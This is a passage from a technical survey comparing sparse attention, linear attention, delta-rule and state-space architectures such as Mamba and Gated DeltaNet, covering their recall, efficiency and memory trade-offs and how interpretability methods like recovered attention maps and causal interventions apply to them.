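Meister and colleagues tested whether attention weights identify the input words behind a decision. Draye and colleagues later tested how many components, or how large a circuit, a researcher needs to reproduce a behavior. These are different measures of legibility, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other. A circuit of nine heads is small even if each head's inputs are vectors that combine many words, and a sparse attention layer can follow an encoder that has already mixed information from all the words.

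The models also differ. Sparsemax in a classifier does not reduce the encoder's mixing of information between positions, and its weights must still sum to one. Draye and colleagues penalized links in every attention layer of a language model, where attention is the only way for information to move between positions. Fewer links should mean less mixing, so the main objection to sparse attention may apply less to these models. They did not test this, but one could do so by deleting each word from a prompt in turn and checking whether the words whose removal changes the prediction are those still connected to it through attention links.

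### What made the circuits smaller?

Some of the reduction in links follows from the method. The sentence about Mary and John has about 15 tokens, so GPT-2's 144 heads have about 17,280 possible links. If the average rate of 0.22 percent applied to this prompt, only about 38 links would be open, and no circuit could use more than that. The reduction in heads is better evidence, because the remaining links could have been scattered among the 144 heads.

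The ranking may also exaggerate the difference. As Kadem and Zheng note, redundancy can hide a component's importance in tests that remove one component at a time. A head with a backup gets a low rank, and the search has to include many other heads before it reaches 90 percent. If training for sparsity removes redundancy, a simple search will work better on the sparse model, even if the two models' smallest possible circuits are closer in size than the ones it finds. That would still help researchers who depend on simple searches.

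The sparse models perform slightly worse. A loss increase of 0.02 raises perplexity by about 2 percent, and 0.04 raises it by about 4 percent. The true gap may be somewhat larger, because the sparse models received 1.2 million and 400,000 further training steps, while the dense comparison models received none and might have improved with the same extra training.

Texts of 64 or 512 tokens are also too short to test whether a model can manage with so few links when it has to find information far away. In a preliminary check, Draye and colleagues trained dense and sparse versions of Llama 3.2 1B on texts of 8,192 tokens. With about 0.4 percent of links open, the sparse model found a sentence hidden in a long text about as often as the dense one (91.9 and 91.8 percent), and likewise a passkey (92.2 and 92.5 percent). They did not look for circuits at this length.

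A more serious problem for studying the normalization rule is that the gates change two things at once. They set individual weights to zero and remove the sum-to-one constraint, because the remaining weights are not rescaled. If softmax gives three tokens weights of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 and only the first gate is open, the weights become 0.84, 0 and 0. If all gates are closed, the head outputs nothing. The model can close them all by lowering every score by the same amount, which leaves the softmax weights unchanged.

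Heads in the sparse GPT-2 model must often attend to nothing. If each token's attention weights had to sum to one, a head would need at least one link per token, or 64 of the 2,080 possible links in a 64-token text. That is 3.1 percent, 14 times the share that Draye and colleagues report. With about five links per head, the average head outputs exactly zero at more than 90 percent of positions, so much of the apparent sparsity in GPT-2 is abstention. Attention sinks changed accordingly. Attention to the first token stays high through the later layers of the original GPT-2, but is nearly zero from the sixth layer on in the sparse version. For OLMo, the minimum at 512 tokens is 0.39 percent, just under the reported 0.44, so these figures alone don't show whether its heads also abstain.

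The circuits may thus have shrunk because each head reads from fewer tokens, because idle heads no longer write small amounts through a sink, or because the penalty favors using few heads. Researchers could separate these explanations with two further experiments, comparing circuits at the same loss. One would rescale the open links to sum to one, which allows sparsity without abstention. The other would give each head a single gate per position, which allows abstention without choosing among tokens. Abstention alone may not be enough to shrink circuits, since sink logits made attention maps cleaner in the synthetic task with multiple heads but left the number of necessary heads about the same.

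The circuits also come from a new model, so they don't necessarily show how the original GPT-2 solves a task. The most important heads in the sparse and original versions overlapped by 40 to 50 percent, and their individual links by only 5 to 10 percent, compared with 2 to 5 percent for randomly matched heads. Draye and colleagues regard this reorganization as the purpose of the method.

### Sparsity for speed and sparsity for reading

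Designers also make attention sparse to save computation, for example by letting each token attend only to a window of recent tokens or to the k earlier tokens with the highest scores. Draye and colleagues argue that neither method makes models much easier to read. A fixed window does not reflect what the model has learned, and a top-k rule gives every query the same number of links, even when a head has nothing to do for that query. A small k removes links the model needs, while a large k leaves the patterns too dense to interpret.

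The other successes of sparsity also come from models that researchers trained to be readable. They show that whether a value is exactly zero matters more than its size. Barez and colleagues describe an early attempt called SoLU, which multiplies each MLP neuron's input by a softmax over the neurons in its layer, so that strong neurons suppress weak ones. With SoLU, more neurons each represented a single concept. But the weak neurons still carried mixtures of other concepts at low strength, and a later layer normalization could amplify these values again because they were not exactly zero.

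*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) sets model parameters to exactly zero. After every training step, the method keeps only the largest entries of each weight matrix, and the number it keeps gradually falls. According to Barez and colleagues, each neuron then receives input from far fewer others, and interventions confirm that the small circuits are both necessary and sufficient for the behavior. Sparsity reduces capability somewhat, but larger models offer a better trade-off.

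*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined weight-sparse models one parameter at a time. In two sparse models, about 15 and 10 percent of the nonzero parameters had an interpretation that held up on new data, compared with about 1 percent in a dense model of similar size. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the parameters with the largest effect on the loss had such an interpretation. Most parameters therefore remain unexplained, even in models built to be easier to interpret.

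*Sparse Transformer* (2026) lets only a fixed number of MLP neurons be active at a time. The neurons mostly represent single concepts, and the circuits are compact. Making the layers moderately wider can offset the loss in quality from extreme sparsity.

Reading a whole model would probably require sparsity in both attention and MLPs, and sparsity methods differ greatly in how much computation they need. Weight-sparse training takes much more computation than ordinary training, and Barez and colleagues report that it is hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. Draye and colleagues made the attention of a 7-billion-parameter model sparse in two weeks on a single GPU, but its MLPs stayed dense.

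## Linear attention: replacing the list of tokens with a fixed-size memory

Sparse attention reduces the number of tokens a head reads, but the model usually still stores a key and a value for every token because a later query may read them. Linear attention instead stores the whole past in a fixed-size matrix called the recurrent state.

### From softmax to a running total

Katharopoulos and colleagues start from a general form of attention in which any non-negative similarity function can replace softmax's exponential:

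oₜ = Σⱼ sim(qₜ, kⱼ) vⱼ / Σⱼ sim(qₜ, kⱼ)

Choosing exp(q·k / √d) gives softmax. Choosing φ(q)·φ(k) lets the query move outside both sums, and the model can then update what remains inside them one token at a time:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + φ(kₜ) vₜᵀ

zₜ = zₜ₋₁ + φ(kₜ)

oₜ = Sₜᵀ φ(qₜ) / (zₜ · φ(qₜ))

S is the recurrent state and z is a vector that supplies the denominator. Both start at zero. Katharopoulos and colleagues set φ(x) to ELU(x) + 1, which is x + 1 for positive x and eˣ for negative x. Unlike ReLU, this function has a nonzero gradient when x is negative.

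If keys and values have 128 entries each, the state has 128 × 128 = 16,384 entries. A softmax head stores 256 entries per token, so the state takes as much memory as a softmax head uses for 64 tokens, however long the text is.

### Why later designs drop the denominator

The denominator keeps the weights on a fixed scale, but it can make training unstable. *The Devil in Linear Transformer* (Qin, Han and colleagues, 2022) compares the derivative of a weight w with respect to its own score s under softmax and linear attention. Softmax's derivative is w(1 − w), which is at most 0.25. Linear attention's is w(1 − w) / s, which has no upper limit as s approaches zero. For example, under linear attention, scores of 1 and 3 give weights of 0.25 and 0.75, and the first weight has a derivative of 0.19. Scores of 0.001 and 0.003 give the same weights but raise that derivative to 188.

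Removing the denominator raised the model's perplexity from 4.98 to 797, because nothing then limited the size of the output. When the output was rescaled to a standard size instead, perplexity was 4.94. With this rescaling, the gradients also varied less during training than with the denominator, and slightly less than with softmax.

In *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) add that z keeps growing as the text gets longer, because it is a sum of positive numbers. They divided each φ(k) and φ(q) by the sum of its entries, after which their language models no longer needed the denominator.

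Many current designs combine both remedies. Gated DeltaNet, introduced in *Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024), scales queries and keys to length 1, then normalizes the output and multiplies it by an output gate. *ReGLA* (2025) found that output normalization still helped when the size of φ was limited. But normalizing only at the end lets the values before it grow without limit, which *RADLADS* (2025) suggests may be catastrophic in deep models. *RADLADS* instead scaled the keys in advance and needed neither output normalization nor a denominator.

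Without the denominator, the weights no longer have to sum to one, and they can be negative if φ allows it. A head could then output almost nothing by keeping all its weights near zero. Output normalization largely undoes this, because it scales a small output back up to the standard size. In Gated DeltaNet, the output gate comes after the normalization, so the gate can still shrink the head's output to near zero.

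### Interference and the delta rule

The recurrent state works like a memory that stores values under keys. Leaving out φ and the denominator, suppose that all keys have length 1. Reading the memory with a stored key kⱼ then returns

vⱼ + Σ (kᵢ · kⱼ) vᵢ

where the sum runs over all other stored tokens i. This sum is interference, and it vanishes for any stored values only if the other keys are orthogonal to kⱼ. As Schlag and colleagues point out, a space of d dimensions has room for at most d orthogonal keys, so a text with more than d tokens can exceed the memory's capacity.

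Suppose a head stores the value 5 under the key (1, 0) and then the value 1 under the key (0.6, 0.8). The dot product of the keys is 0.6. An additive memory holds 5 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (5.6, 0.8), so it returns 5.6 for the first key and 4 for the second.

The delta rule, which Schlag and colleagues brought to linear attention from a 1960 learning rule, first reads what the memory returns for the new key. It then writes only the difference between the new value and that result:

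Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ kₜ (vₜ − Sₜ₋₁ᵀ kₜ)ᵀ

The model computes the writing strength β, usually between 0 and 1, from the current token. With β = 1, the example works as follows:

1. After the first write, the memory is (5, 0).
2. Reading it with the second key returns 5 × 0.6 = 3, but the new value is 1, so the difference is −2.
3. Adding −2 × (0.6, 0.8) changes the memory to (3.8, −1.6).
4. The second key now returns 3.8 × 0.6 − 1.6 × 0.8 = 1, which is correct, but the first key returns 3.8 instead of 5.

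The delta rule therefore guarantees accurate recall of the newest association but makes recall of older ones with similar keys less accurate. The table compares other rules on the same example. In the table, "forgetting" means halving the values in memory before the second write.

| Rule | Result for (1, 0), stored value 5 | Result for (0.6, 0.8), stored value 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 5.6 | 4.0 |
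| Additive, with denominator | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Additive, with forgetting | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| Delta rule | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| Delta rule, with forgetting | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Softmax, with dot products multiplied by 10 | 4.93 | 1.07 |

Softmax comes close to both values because it gives nearly all the weight to the matching key. A linear memory could get both exactly right, since the memory (5, −2.5) returns 5 and 1. The delta rule does not reach this solution because each write is a single gradient step on the squared error for the newest pair alone.

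If the head stores 5 under (1, 0) twice, an additive memory returns 10. The delta rule avoids this doubling because, as *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) explains, it doesn't change a memory that already returns the right value.

Trained models often don't use all of their capacity. *On State Reduction in Linear Attention* (Nazari and Rusch, 2026) found that a few directions dominate the states of trained models. Removing about half of the key and query channels, which halves the state, often increased perplexity only modestly. A larger state may therefore not help much unless the model also learns to spread its keys out.

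### Forgetting, and the link to state-space models

An additive memory keeps everything, including what the model no longer needs. Many designs therefore multiply the old state by a forgetting gate α between 0 and 1 before each write:

Sₜ = αₜ Sₜ₋₁ + kₜ vₜᵀ

The model computes α from the current token. An α near 0 clears the memory, for example when the topic changes. If α stays at 0.99, a token's weight falls to 37 percent of its original value after 100 tokens and to 0.004 percent after 1,000.

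This is also the update rule of Mamba-2, although Mamba comes from a different tradition. State-space models describe a system whose hidden state h changes with each input x, according to hₜ = A hₜ₋₁ + B xₜ, and whose output is C hₜ. Mamba lets these quantities depend on the current token. Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, showed that such models are closely related to attention. If A is a single number, the output is

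yₜ = Σₛ (Aₜ × … × Aₛ₊₁) (Cₜ · Bₛ) xₛ

The survey *Visual Mamba* (2024) matches C to the query, B to the key, x to the value and A to the forgetting gate. Dao and Gu used the connection to design Mamba-2, whose core layer is two to eight times faster than Mamba's.

A forgetting gate weakens all associations equally, while the delta rule changes mainly those with keys similar to the current one. Gated DeltaNet combines them:

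Sₜ = αₜ (I − βₜ kₜ kₜᵀ) Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ kₜ vₜᵀ

To show what each part contributes, Yang and colleagues hid an item in a long text and asked models with 1.3 billion parameters to retrieve it. Oh, Yun and colleagues later repeated these tests in *Integral DeltaNet* (2026) with their own models of the same size, also trained on 100 billion tokens of the same web dataset. The table shows accuracy in percent.

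| Hidden item | Study | Mamba-2 (forgetting) | DeltaNet (delta rule) | Gated DeltaNet (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number in repetitive text, 8,000 tokens | Yang and colleagues | 30.4 | 98.8 | 91.8 |
| | Oh and colleagues | 21.4 | 100.0 | 63.6 |
| Number in ordinary text, 4,000 tokens | Yang and colleagues | 56.2 | 18.6 | 92.2 |
| | Oh and colleagues | 65.8 | 80.6 | 89.8 |
| Long random code in ordinary text, 4,000 tokens | Yang and colleagues | 4.6 | 22.4 | 27.6 |
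| | Oh and colleagues | 13.2 | 21.0 | 20.0 |

Both studies found that Mamba-2 loses information that DeltaNet keeps. Yang and colleagues also concluded that DeltaNet needs a forgetting gate to clear irrelevant text from its memory. They based this mainly on DeltaNet's accuracy on ordinary text, which was only 18.6 percent. In the later study, that accuracy was 80.6 percent, and at 8,000 tokens DeltaNet did better than Gated DeltaNet, which has this gate. The benefit of forgetting is therefore less certain than the earlier result suggested.

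Two newer designs refine the gates. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), from Moonshot AI, gives each key channel its own forgetting rate. Gated DeltaNet-2 (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, May 2026) also has a separate erase gate for each key channel and write gate for each value channel.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues also trained a version of the same size with similar gates but purely additive writes. Its accuracy was 7 to 18 points lower on three hidden-item tests, which is good evidence that the delta rule helps when associations compete. On more realistic retrieval tasks, the difference was only 0.8 points.

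### Why a fixed state cannot copy everything

Suppose a model has to repeat a random text of L tokens from a vocabulary of D tokens, so there are Dᴸ possible texts. Once the model has read the text, everything it writes depends only on its state. Two texts that lead to the same state therefore get the same copy, and at most one of the copies is right. If the state can take M different values, the model can copy at most M texts correctly:

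error rate ≥ 1 − M / Dᴸ

*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener et al., 2024) proves this for any model with a fixed-size state, whatever its parameters and however much it computes per token. A model whose state holds fewer than L log₂ D − 1 bits therefore fails on more than half of all texts.

By contrast, they construct a two-layer softmax transformer that finds the earlier occurrence of the last few tokens and copies what followed, much like induction. The model's size needs to grow only logarithmically with the text length, although the keys and values it stores still grow with the text.

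With a vocabulary of 50,000, each random token carries about 15.6 bits, so the counting limit for 1,000 numbers of 32 bits each is about 2,000 tokens. In practice, models fail with far fewer tokens because they have to learn a good encoding and because similar keys interfere.

Jelassi and colleagues trained models with about 160 million parameters to copy random strings of up to 300 letters. Transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as the best fixed-state model. When the training strings had at most 50 letters, Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as the test strings exceeded that length, while transformers' accuracy declined gradually. Existing Pythia transformers were also much better at looking up a number in a phone book in the prompt than existing Mamba models of similar size, even though the Mamba models had lower perplexity.

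Looking up a single item can require as much memory as copying the whole input if the question comes last. If a model reads n random bits before being told which one to report, its state has to preserve all of them. Steifer (2026), in *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders*, proves that for a similar task, Gated DeltaNet's state needs at least n − 1 bits. Writing intermediate steps after the question does not help, because they cannot recover information the state has already lost.

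### How recall stands in 2026

The next table shows average accuracy in percent on six retrieval tasks, such as extracting facts from web pages and answering questions about a passage. Every model has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens of the same dataset.

| Model | Yang and colleagues | Hatamizadeh and colleagues | Oh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax transformer | 37.0 | 38.1 | 45.6 |
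| Mamba-2 | 29.8 | 26.8 | 28.6 |
| DeltaNet | 26.2 | – | 32.8 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 30.6 | 28.1 | 34.7 |
| KDA | – | 28.7 | 35.4 |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | – | 29.9 | 32.3 |
| Integral KDA | – | – | 37.3 |

In each study, softmax scores 6 to 8 points higher than the best fixed-state model. The ranking of the fixed-state models is less consistent across studies. Gated DeltaNet-2 ranked first in its designers' own comparison but below both KDA and Gated DeltaNet in the later one.

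The gap is largest on tasks where the model has to find the answer in the text. In Oh and colleagues' comparison, softmax scored 65.7 percent on extracting facts from medical reports, and the best fixed-state model scored 35.1. The scores were 62.8 and 62.9 on TriviaQA, where a model can sometimes answer the general-knowledge questions without the text. The gap hardly shows up in perplexity. KDA's perplexity on Wikipedia text was slightly lower than softmax's.

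How well fixed-state models compare with softmax attention also depends on the strength of the softmax baseline. When the text contained several keys and the model had to return the value for one of them, Hatamizadeh and colleagues' transformer scored 38.2 percent at 4,000 tokens, about the same as Gated DeltaNet-2. Oh and colleagues' transformer scored 77.0 percent, far ahead of all their fixed-state models. The advantage reversed beyond the training length of about 4,000 tokens. At 8,000 tokens, both studies' transformers failed completely at finding a number in repetitive text, while Gated DeltaNet-2 succeeded 97.8 percent of the time.

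Oh and colleagues designed Integral KDA, which keeps a second state that holds a running average of the first state's earlier versions. They motivate it with a conflict that no single linear memory can resolve. If k₁ = k₂ + k₃, the result for k₁ is always the sum of the results for k₂ and k₃. When both of those results favor "yes", the result for k₁ does too, even if its stored answer was "no". A second state can preserve the older answer, and a query-dependent gate sets how much to read from each state.

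Another remedy is to keep some softmax layers, as Qwen3-Next does, but retrieval can still get worse as the input grows. In *FG²-GDN*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2026) used softmax attention in every fourth layer. On a hard retrieval test with several keys, accuracy still fell from 56 percent at 4,000 tokens to 13 percent at 16,000 with Gated DeltaNet in the other layers, and from 71 to 20 percent with KDA.

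### Keeping track of a changing state

A recurrent state has an advantage when the model has to track something that changes, such as whether a switch is on or off. The simplest example is PARITY, the task of deciding whether a string contains an even number of a's.

The delta rule multiplies the part of the state along the current key by 1 − β, so β = 2 reverses its sign. Suppose a start token stores the number 1, each "a" uses β = 2 and writes nothing new, and each "b" uses β = 0. For "abaa", the stored number becomes −1, −1, 1 and then −1. It is negative whenever the number of a's so far is odd, so one stored number is enough to track whether the count is odd or even in a string of any length.

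Softmax models can solve PARITY in theory. Steifer proves that at fixed numerical precision and depth, they need to write out intermediate steps, and the number of steps must grow at least as fast as some power of the text's length.

Some fixed-state models lack this advantage. Limiting β to values below 1, as is usual, prevents the sign reversal, and so does a positive forgetting gate like Mamba-2's. Steifer cites a proof by Grazzi and colleagues that linear recurrent models cannot solve PARITY at finite precision if all the eigenvalues of their state transitions are positive. He shows that Gated DeltaNet can still solve PARITY with the usual range of β if every letter appears twice. *Mamba-3* (2026) uses complex numbers in its state transitions, which can rotate the state, and a half turn multiplies it by −1.

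There is little evidence so far that this helps with ordinary text. When Hatamizadeh and colleagues let the erase gates in Gated DeltaNet-2 go up to 2, perplexity rose from 15.90 to 15.95, and average retrieval accuracy barely changed. Standard language benchmarks may contain few problems that require exact tracking over many steps.

### Speed and memory

Efficiency is the main reason to accept weaker recall. Oh and colleagues compared models with 1.3 billion parameters, each generating eight texts at a time on one Nvidia B300 processor. They calculated memory use from the models' designs and measured the time per step, excluding the time to read the prompt.

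| Model | Memory at 4,000 tokens | Memory at 64,000 tokens | Time at 4,000 tokens | Time at 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax transformer | 7.8 GiB | 83.7 GiB | 5.2 ms | 42.6 ms |
| Mamba-2 | 2.9 GiB | 2.9 GiB | 2.2 ms | 2.2 ms |
| Gated DeltaNet | 2.9 GiB | 2.9 GiB | 2.5 ms | 2.5 ms |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | 2.9 GiB | 2.9 GiB | 3.2 ms | 3.2 ms |
| Integral KDA | 3.0 GiB | 3.0 GiB | 4.6 ms | 4.6 ms |

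Gated DeltaNet was twice as fast as softmax at 4,000 tokens and 17 times as fast at 64,000, where it needed less than 4 percent of the memory. Softmax models that compress their keys and values, as Kimi K2 does, would need less memory than this softmax baseline, but their memory use would still grow with the length of the text.

The advantage in training also depends on text length. Updating the state token by token would make poor use of a graphics processor, so training programs split the text into fixed-length chunks. They use matrix multiplications to process all the tokens in a chunk at once, then pass the state to the next chunk. Yang and colleagues found that softmax still trained fastest on texts of 2,000 tokens because its software is highly optimized. On longer texts, softmax slowed down, while the fixed-state models kept nearly the same speed.

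### What becomes of the attention weights

If an additive memory has no denominator, a researcher can reconstruct a token's attention weight by taking the dot product of the query and the token's key. If the memory also has a forgetting gate, the researcher multiplies that product by every value of α since the token.

Under the delta rule, the weight of an earlier token also depends on the keys of the tokens after it. In the example with two stored values, the query (1, 0) gives the tokens weights of 1 and 0.6 under the additive rule. The delta rule lowers the first weight to 0.64, so the output is 0.64 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 3.8.

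Nazari and Rusch rewrite the delta rule as an additive memory that stores corrections instead of values, which gives a second way to split up the same output. The corrections here are 5 and −2 and the weights are again 1 and 0.6, so the output is 1 × 5 + 0.6 × (−2) = 3.8.

The second token's contribution is therefore +0.6 by one account and −1.2 by the other. Setting the token's value to zero lowers the output by 0.6, as the first account predicts, and skipping its update entirely raises the output by 1.2, as the second predicts.

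## What interpretability methods find inside linear-attention and state-space models

Efficient attention has a reputation for being harder to interpret than softmax attention. The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (Singh, 2026) quantifies this view by scoring 21 methods from 1 to 10 on efficiency, expressiveness and interpretability. It concludes that no method reaches the best scores on all three. The standard transformer gets 4 for efficiency and 6 for interpretability, while Mamba gets 10 for efficiency and 5 for interpretability.

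These scores are weak evidence of a trade-off between efficiency and interpretability. Singh assigned them alone and assumes each could be off by one point, which is as large as the interpretability gap between the transformer and Mamba. Mamba-2 gets 10 and 6, matching the transformer on interpretability. Across the 21 methods, the correlation between efficiency and interpretability is only −0.07. Singh also says the interpretability scores mainly reflect which tools and theories exist for each design, so a low score may mean only that fewer researchers have studied it. A better test is to apply the same methods to both kinds of model.

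### Recovering weights from a recurrent state

A recurrent layer never computes a weight for each pair of tokens, but a researcher can derive these weights from its update rule. In the gated delta rule, as *STEPQuant* (2026) writes it, each new token multiplies everything already in memory by a matrix of its own, Mᵢ = (I − βᵢ kᵢ kᵢᵀ) Dᵢ, where βᵢ is the writing strength and Dᵢ applies the forgetting gate. The weight of token j for the query at position t is therefore

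wₜⱼ = βⱼ qₜᵀ Mₜ Mₜ₋₁ ⋯ Mⱼ₊₁ kⱼ

In the earlier example, a head stored 5 under the key (1, 0) and then 1 under (0.6, 0.8), with β = 1 and no forgetting. The second token's matrix turns the first key into (0.64, −0.48). The query (1, 0) gives the first item a weight of 0.64 and the second a weight of 0.6, for a total of 1.24. The query (0, 1) gives them weights of −0.48 and 0.8, for a total of 0.32.

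The totals vary because, as *KDA+* (2026) notes, recent delta-rule models have no attention normalizer. Weights can be negative because queries and keys can point in opposite directions, or because the delta rule subtracts part of what is already in memory. In the example, the query (0, 1) is orthogonal to the first key, so an additive memory would give the first item a weight of zero. The −0.48 comes entirely from the second token's correction. A weight far from zero therefore doesn't always mean that the query matched the token.

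Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, derived attention weights for the original Mamba. Each of its channels has its own forgetting rates and therefore its own attention map. *LaTIM* (2025) points out that this makes manual inspection infeasible, since a Mamba model with 370 million parameters has 48 layers of 1,024 channels, or about 49,000 maps for a single text, compared with 144 in GPT-2. Mamba-2 has far fewer because groups of channels share a map, much as in an attention head. *LaTIM* aims for a single map per layer that measures each token's total contribution. Ali and colleagues average the maps over channels, which is simpler but can hide information, because weights of 0.5 and −0.5 for the same token average to zero.

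Mamba's attention maps looked similar to those of a Pythia transformer when they were plotted side by side, with links between distant tokens appearing mainly in deeper layers. But the plots use rescaled absolute values for Mamba, so they show neither the sign of a weight nor its original size.

### Do the recovered weights predict anything?

Ali and colleagues tested their maps on image classifiers, where each token is a patch of the image. They blacked out from 10 to 90 percent of the pixels, in order of relevance according to the maps, and measured accuracy at each stage. If the maps are good, accuracy should fall quickly when the most relevant pixels are removed first and slowly when the least relevant are removed first. The table shows average accuracy in percent for a small Mamba and a small transformer.

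| How the maps are combined | Mamba, most relevant first | Mamba, least relevant first | Transformer, most relevant first | Transformer, least relevant first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over layers | 17.3 | 34.0 | 20.7 | 40.8 |
| Multiplied through the layers | 18.8 | 41.9 | 20.6 | 43.5 |
| Combined with gradients | 16.6 | 39.6 | 15.4 | 48.1 |

Ali and colleagues suggest that Mamba may be more sensitive to black patches, which would lower its accuracy in both orders. This would have less effect on the difference between the two orders. That difference is 17 points for Mamba and 20 for the transformer with averaged maps, 23 for both when the maps are multiplied through the layers, and 23 for Mamba and 33 for the transformer with gradients. Recovered weights are therefore about as informative as softmax weights when researchers use the maps alone. The transformer's clear lead with gradients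 may be partly because the gradient method was designed for transformers. Ali and colleagues also warn that such scores are meant for comparing explanation methods on one model, not for ranking models.

These maps cover only Mamba's recurrence. A Mamba layer also contains a short convolution, which mixes each token with the few before it, and a gate that scales the output. Zimerman, Ali and Wolf (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, fold all of this into one matrix per channel:

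H = W α Z M

M is the convolution, Z the activation function, α the map recovered from the recurrence and W the gate. The activation function fits into the product because it multiplies each input x by sigmoid(x), which the model already computes. In experiments, the fuller maps explained Mamba's outputs better than the earlier ones did. Similar maps can be derived for Mamba-2, RWKV (a recurrent language model with a form of linear attention) and Griffin (a gated recurrent model).

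The product reproduces the layer's output exactly for a given text. But W, α and Z all depend on the text, so the map can mispredict what happens after an intervention that changes them. QK-norm creates the same problem on a smaller scale, with two text-dependent numbers per attention score.

### Where models store an association

Attention maps show where information could flow, so researchers use interventions to find out which information a model uses. *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models* (Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) uses interventions to compare seven architectures on associative recall. In this task, a model reads pairs of keys and values followed by one of the keys, and must produce that key's value. For example, after "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", the answer is 3.

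Small models were trained from scratch on about 100,000 examples, each with 32 pairs. In the best models of each type, the average probability of the right answer was 100 percent with softmax attention, 98.9 percent with Based (which alternates short convolutions with linear attention), 90.3 percent with Mamba and 85.3 percent with DeltaNet.

To find out how each model solved the task, they corrupted the relevant key in the list, which made the question nearly unanswerable. They then restored the original activation at a single position, at the input to the second layer. The position that brings the answer back shows how far the information about the key had traveled by then:

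- If it is the key's own position, the first layer has not yet moved the information.
- If it is the value's position, the first layer has attached the key to its value, and a later layer still has to look it up. This is induction.
- If it is the final query, the first layer has already done the whole lookup.

The table shows the probability of the right answer in percent for models of width 256.

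| Model | Original | Key corrupted | Restored at the key | Restored at the value | Restored at the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |

Based and DeltaNet both use forms of linear attention, but Based behaves like softmax attention and DeltaNet behaves like Mamba. The normalization rule therefore does not determine where a model stores the association.

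Short convolutions matter more. When Arora and colleagues shortened Mamba's convolution from its usual four tokens to two, the model still learned the task. With one token or no convolution, it failed almost completely, because the layer could no longer detect which key came just before a value. The Based model also failed when they replaced its short convolution with a long one. But a short convolution is not enough for good recall. Hyena, which is built on long convolutions, also has a short one, and its best result was 29.9 percent.

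Current models also use short convolutions. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), the one in Qwen3.5's Gated DeltaNet layers spans four tokens and supplies the local position information that rotary encoding would otherwise provide.

### Mamba's induction is one token late

The first experiment suggests that Mamba retrieves values in a single step, but the experiment intervened only on what passes between layers. Unlike Based, which has its convolution in a separate layer, Mamba has a convolution inside each layer, so Arora and colleagues repeated the test on that convolution's output.

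In nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task to some degree, they found two steps after all. The first layer's convolution moved the key's information to the next key, which is the token after the value in this task, and the recurrence then used it for the lookup. They conclude that Mamba also performs induction, with both steps in one layer. They did not examine DeltaNet's layers in the same way, so its apparent single step may also be an artifact of where they looked.

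Wang, Ge and colleagues (*Towards Universality*, 2024) had already found the same delay in a 130-million-parameter Mamba language model. They gave it texts with the pattern A B … A and replaced parts of its computation with the corresponding parts from a text with a different A or B. Replacing the recurrent state in layer 17 of 24 reduced the model's preference for B the most. The important information entered that state at the token after B, where the convolution had combined A and B.

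In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", Mamba therefore stores the link between "cat" and "sat" at "on". A map recovered from the recurrence alone would show the second "cat" reading from "on", although the model is retrieving "sat". The fuller maps of Zimerman and colleagues avoid this error because they also trace information back through the convolution. A softmax induction head's map points directly to "sat".

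*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) reports a one-token shift in a different task. A 370-million-parameter Mamba model reads a sentence that introduces three friends, such as Isaac, Lucas and Lauren, and the start of a second sentence in which Lauren and Isaac give someone a necklace. The model should predict the remaining name, "Lucas", and does so about 96 percent of the time.

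To find which of the 48 layers move the necessary information between tokens, they first blocked this movement in every layer by feeding in activations from a prompt with a different answer. They then unblocked layers one at a time, each time choosing the one that helped most, until accuracy reached about 90 percent. Every set of unblocked layers they found included layers 15 and 39 (counting from zero), and layer 39 was always chosen first. Further interventions showed that the convolution in layer 39 moves each name one token forward.

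Ensign and Garriga-Alonso could also control the model's answer. For each name, they averaged the input to layer 39's recurrence at the token after the name. When they subtracted one name's average and added another's, the model preferred the new name more than 95 percent of the time. This is good evidence that the layer represents names as directions that researchers can add and subtract. Averages from the first three name positions were interchangeable, but they worked much less well for the repeated names in the second sentence. Some earlier layer must therefore mark a name as repeated, but Ensign and Garriga-Alonso did not find out how.

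Automatic circuit-finding tools made for transformers also worked on Mamba. One found a sparse set of connections between layers that preserved 85 percent accuracy. A second tool then removed more connections within and between layers, and accuracy on new examples was 88 percent. The study had no matched transformer for comparison, so it is unclear whether Mamba's circuit is larger or smaller than a softmax model's.

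Mamba models of three very different sizes show the same delay. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Ensign and Garriga-Alonso can explain it, and Wang and colleagues note that Mamba could in principle write the information without the delay.

### Steering, lenses and probes

Many interpretability tools work without attention weights by reading or changing the residual stream, which Mamba and RWKV also have. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) tested three such tools. It compared the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba with BTLM, a 3-billion-parameter transformer trained on the same dataset. For steering, it also compared the 7-billion-parameter versions of RWKV and Llama 2.

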